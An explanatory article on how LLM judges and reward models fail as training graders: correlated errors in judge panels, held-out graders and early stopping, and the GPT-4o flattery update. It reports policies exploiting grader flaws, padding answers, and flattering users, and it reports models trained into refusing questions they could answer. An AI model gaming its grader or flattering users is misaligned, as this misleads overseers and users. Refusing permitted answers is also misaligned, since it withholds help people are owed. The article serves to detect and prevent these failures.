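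The update had passed its automatic evaluations, none of which tested specifically for flattery. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and product usage. If people tend to approve of flattery, a policy trained on their approval will also do well in such a trial. The expert testers were the closest to held-out graders. OpenAI gives no measurements in its account and calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from it how much the new reward contributed.

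### Which graders to hold out, and when to stop

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Before training, list the kinds of bad answer that the training grader accepts, and measure how often the starting policy writes each kind. Multiply that frequency by the grader's acceptance rate. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the flaw with the highest product was the first to be exploited in all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred. These were small models on maths problems, with the flaws planted in advance.
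2. Hold out a strong grader from a different company and give it the training rubric. It will look for credit that the training grader should not have given.
3. Hold out another grader that doesn't see the rubric, and have it score relevance, factuality and completeness separately. A rise in completeness alongside a fall in relevance is a sign of padding.
4. Rescore the policy every 20 to 25 steps until training ends, on questions that are not in the training set. In Wang and colleagues' testbed, a single check at step 100 would have come too early for four of the six failures.
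5. Track answer length, and have people read a sample of early and late answers side by side.

The company that made the grader matters because a policy can learn to exploit weaknesses that related models share. The policies in the previous section that got inflated scores from their oracle, an OpenAI model, also got them from GPT-4.1, which is also from OpenAI.

*Judging the Judges*, a study of rubric training by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (the earlier study of length bias has the same title), shows why answer length is worth tracking. After training against GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before. A length penalty can help in some cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it halved the average answer length and slightly raised the score.

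Rescoring is affordable because it needs few answers. Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per token for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o-mini. A training run that grades 500 answers per step grades 12,500 every 25 steps. Rescoring 300 answers that often, at 20 times the price, would cost as much as grading another 6,000, which would add about half to the grading bill. Rescoring every 50 steps would add about a quarter.

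Training should stop when a held-out score has fallen clearly below its best value at two checks in a row while the training score is still rising. The developer can then return to the best saved copy. How large a fall counts as clear depends on the number of questions. If the change in score on each question has a standard deviation of 25 points, 300 questions give a margin of error of 1.96 × 25/√300, or about 2.8 points. The panel's score in medicine fell by only 1.9 points from its peak, and detecting a fall of 2 points would take about 600 questions. Waiting for the training score to level off is no substitute for this check, because quality may have started to decline earlier, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

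Stopping training early enough can help more than changing the reward. Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that a shortcut isn't rewarded every time. On science questions, leaving out half raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the policy trained without this change had scored 67.5% at its peak.

Once a developer has used held-out scores to choose a copy, those scores are no longer independent. The chosen copy was probably lucky on those questions, so its score will be slightly too high. Wahi recommends a final set of questions that nobody has used for any earlier decision. New questions don't help if the grader has a bias that the policy has learned to exploit, so the final check should use a new grader as well.

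People who read the answers should also be able to stop a release, even when every score looks good. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

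## When several graders make the same mistake

A held-out grader can reveal that a policy is exploiting its training grader only if the two make different mistakes. Likewise, a panel of judges adds little protection if they are all wrong about the same answers.

Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 30% of bad answers, and the panel passes an answer only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel passes 0.3³ = 2.7% of bad answers. If their errors are identical, it passes 30%. Real panels fall somewhere in between. For example, 20% of the bad answers might be padded in a way that gets past every judge, while each judge independently accepts one in eight of the rest. Each judge's error rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%, but the panel passes 20.2%:

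| Judges who must all accept | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 20.0% | 30% |

When the judges share some of their errors, adding more judges never brings the panel's error rate below 20%. Testing each judge separately can't reveal this limit, because the individual error rates are the same in every column.

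Requiring a unanimous pass also rejects more good answers. If each judge independently rejects 10% of good answers, a panel of three rejects 27% of them. A majority vote rejects only 3%, but it passes 22% of bad answers even when the errors are independent.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a passage. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

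effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Some of the overlap could come from ambiguous items, where the judges may share a defensible reading that most people didn't choose. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

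The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and an average of 67.5% across its members. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A panel therefore mainly protects against choosing a poor judge. The pattern was similar in the study of chatbot replies to messages about psychosis, where Reese and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.74 for the majority vote and 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for the three judges. Finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel is still useful to a team that has none.

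Larger panels reach the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same kind of task. They also raised the accuracy of five- and seven-judge panels by 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing at most two members, even though the removed judges were among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The removed judges had mostly repeated what other strong judges contributed.

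A majority can also outvote a model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

More capable models may make panels less independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend across 349 models. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests and on models that are now old, so they are only indirect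 evidence about grading free text.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, which extends the self-preference described earlier. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges in the study still favoured similar models after adjustment for accuracy, so excluding a judge's own model family from a comparison doesn't guarantee that the comparison is fair.

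Even graders of different types may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of their decision models, which output probabilities instead of text. They couldn't tell how much of the overlap came from shared training and how much from unstated conventions in the human labels.

### Wrong answers that get past every judge

Training can make shared mistakes worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the accepted answers more probable. The model had to answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before.

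Judges from two other families, which had played no part in the training, then scored the same policy. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

Over three runs, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training, so 55% is the most favourable result.

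If the three judges had made errors independently at these rates, they would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers before training. The real panel accepted 44%, only slightly fewer than the Llama judge alone. After training, independent judges would have unanimously accepted 47%. Most of the panel's final error rate therefore comes from the high error rates of its individual members, and training against one judge had raised the rates of all three.

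Using the panel as the training grader didn't solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false-accept rate of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Banning the policy from reasoning makes these results more extreme than they would be in ordinary use. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was 76–88%, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was 9 to 13 points instead of 74. The danger is greatest on questions the policy usually gets wrong, because it has many wrong answers to make convincing.

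### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a remedy that works better than adding judges. A Qwen judge told to solve the problem before scoring still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, and could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

To accept a wrong answer under this rule, the judge has to reach the same wrong answer itself. If it solves the problems independently of the policy, its false-accept rate can't exceed its error rate on the problems, which was about 7% here. Zhou also trained a policy with a stricter version that hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false gains, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

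The experiment's setup favoured this remedy, because the judge could solve 93% of problems that the policy, which was not allowed to reason, mostly got wrong. A weak judge gains nothing from answering first. In a test on programming problems, judges chose among 16 programs, and Zhou compared how often the judges passed the program they chose with how often it worked. Answering first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 percentage points to 23, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64.

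The remedy therefore suits questions with a short answer that the judge can work out and a program can compare. It might extend to factuality in longer answers if a program turned each claim into a question. For the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, the judge would answer "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" without seeing the claim, and the program would compare the judge's answer with 1899.

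For completeness, the judge can list the required points before it sees the answer, then check the answer against that list in a separate call. This is the closest equivalent to writing down the answer first, since completeness has no single answer. Nugget lists and rubrics written in advance already work this way, and they stop a fluent answer from influencing which points count as required. But the limit on false accepts no longer holds, because matching points to prose takes judgment and the list may be incomplete. Other judges may well leave out the same points.

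Zhou leaves rubrics of this kind to future work. A developer could test the idea by deleting one required point from each answer and comparing how often the judge detects the gap with and without a list written in advance.

### Correct answers that every judge rejects

Shared false rejects can also do damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

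Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models hardly learned to abstain, so the researchers also tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest threshold, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge therefore rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it had given the answer a probability of 0.96.

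The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, but this strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including Belgrade for Yugoslavia, but still named nearly all the present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten them.

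To confirm the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those twelve. With a list about as lenient as the answer key, accepting all twelve led Llama to refuse 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals, while rejecting all twelve led it to refuse 90%.

These are the shares of known former-state capitals that each model refused after training with different graders:

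| Grader | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B with a reference answer | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, usual threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% of answers | 85% | 95% |

The majority vote failed because the judges rejected many of the same correct answers. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

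This comparison may make the panel look worse than it is, because the panel had to be as strict as the single judge. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, so it could have been more lenient without accepting more wrong answers. At one such setting, it would have rejected two to four of the twelve training answers, compared with four to eight for single judges. Yue and Vance didn't train a model at that setting.

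The loss was not visible in overall accuracy or abstention rates. Models trained with the strict judges refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict but random rejections. But the judges' rejections had concentrated the refusals on particular kinds of question.

We don't know whether the same thing happens with long answers. In principle, a policy could learn to leave out a whole type of correct statement because its judges reject statements of that type. One experiment tried to test this on a different task, in which models decided which requests to refuse, but it couldn't settle the question because the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

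### What panels can still do

Panels can still reduce over-optimisation when their members' errors differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* considers three ways to combine reward models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose a poor answer deserves a 2, and three reward models give it 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0. The average is 3.4, which still rewards the policy for exploiting the third model. The lowest score is 2.0. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. If all three give it a 6.0, none of the methods helps.

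Later work supports the view that combining graders helps but doesn't remove the errors they share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, but several exploits survived because the models shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that adding reward models averages out their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made training smoother, but accuracy on school mathematics eventually fell while their combined reward kept rising.

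Panels can also work better if their members change from answer to answer. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li and colleagues describe LLM Jury-on-Demand, which draws on ten judges. For each judge, a small model trained on human labels uses features such as length and topic to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a person's. The system then picks the judges predicted to be most reliable for that answer and gives the more reliable ones more weight.

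This method had the highest average agreement with people on groundedness, relevance and completeness. For the groundedness of answers based on retrieved documents, Kendall's tau with human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for an average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. The results for completeness varied by dataset:

| Dataset | Judges chosen per answer | Average of all ten | Best single judge |
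| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ASQA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| QASPER | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The gain on ASQA is clear, but the gain on QASPER is much smaller than the variation between runs. The plain average did slightly worse than the best single judge on all three datasets. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the human labels that show when to trust each judge. Only part of what the system learned transferred to new subject areas.

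Choosing among judges can't help when all of them are wrong. But the predicted reliability of the chosen judges tended to be lower when the panel failed, so a developer could have people grade the answers with low predicted reliability.

### Adding information that the judges don't share

Human labels are especially useful for answers that every judge passes, since nothing else is likely to flag them. If people check 100 such answers and find nine bad ones, the panel's true error rate on unanimous passes is probably between 5% and 16%. People's errors overlap too, though apparently less. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the estimate for the nine LLM judges. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and the majority as correct, so it can't reveal a bias that most people share.

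Giving judges evidence helps more than using a better judge. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, giving three judges the source text raised their accuracy, averaged over correct and faulty claims, from 57–59% to 78–80%. But the judges then share any errors in that text, so judges that check facts about the world should use more than one source.

Adding a small entailment model, which only checks whether one text follows from another, can help. Kumar and colleagues tested one on answers based on supplied text. It found 93% of errors, compared with 92% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the entailment model did little better than chance.

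Reference answers can supply knowledge that all the judges lack, but they don't prevent a threshold from being too strict. In Yue and Vance's main experiment, about 83% of the untrained Llama's answers were right. A grader that accepts only 35% of answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones, however much information it has. At that setting, even the judge with a reference answer taught Llama to refuse many questions about the capitals of former states. An answer key can also be too narrow. On another dataset, grading against the key rejected 37–39% of correct answers, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions.

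Breaking results down by question type can reveal a shared error before training begins. Yue and Vance recommend collecting the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, grouping them by question type, and counting how many the judge rejects. This requires no labels. In their data, the judges rejected 75% of these answers about former states, compared with 39–46% overall. Repeating the breakdown after training shows which types of question the model has stopped answering.

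Rare kinds of question need extra examples in the test set. If a judge rejects four of twelve correct answers, its true rejection rate for that kind of question could be anywhere from 14% to 61%. Yet in one strict setting, four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse 85% of the unseen questions about former states' capitals that it knew the answers to. Yue and Vance wrote questions about 270 former states by hand to measure this loss, because the ordinary test set contained too few.
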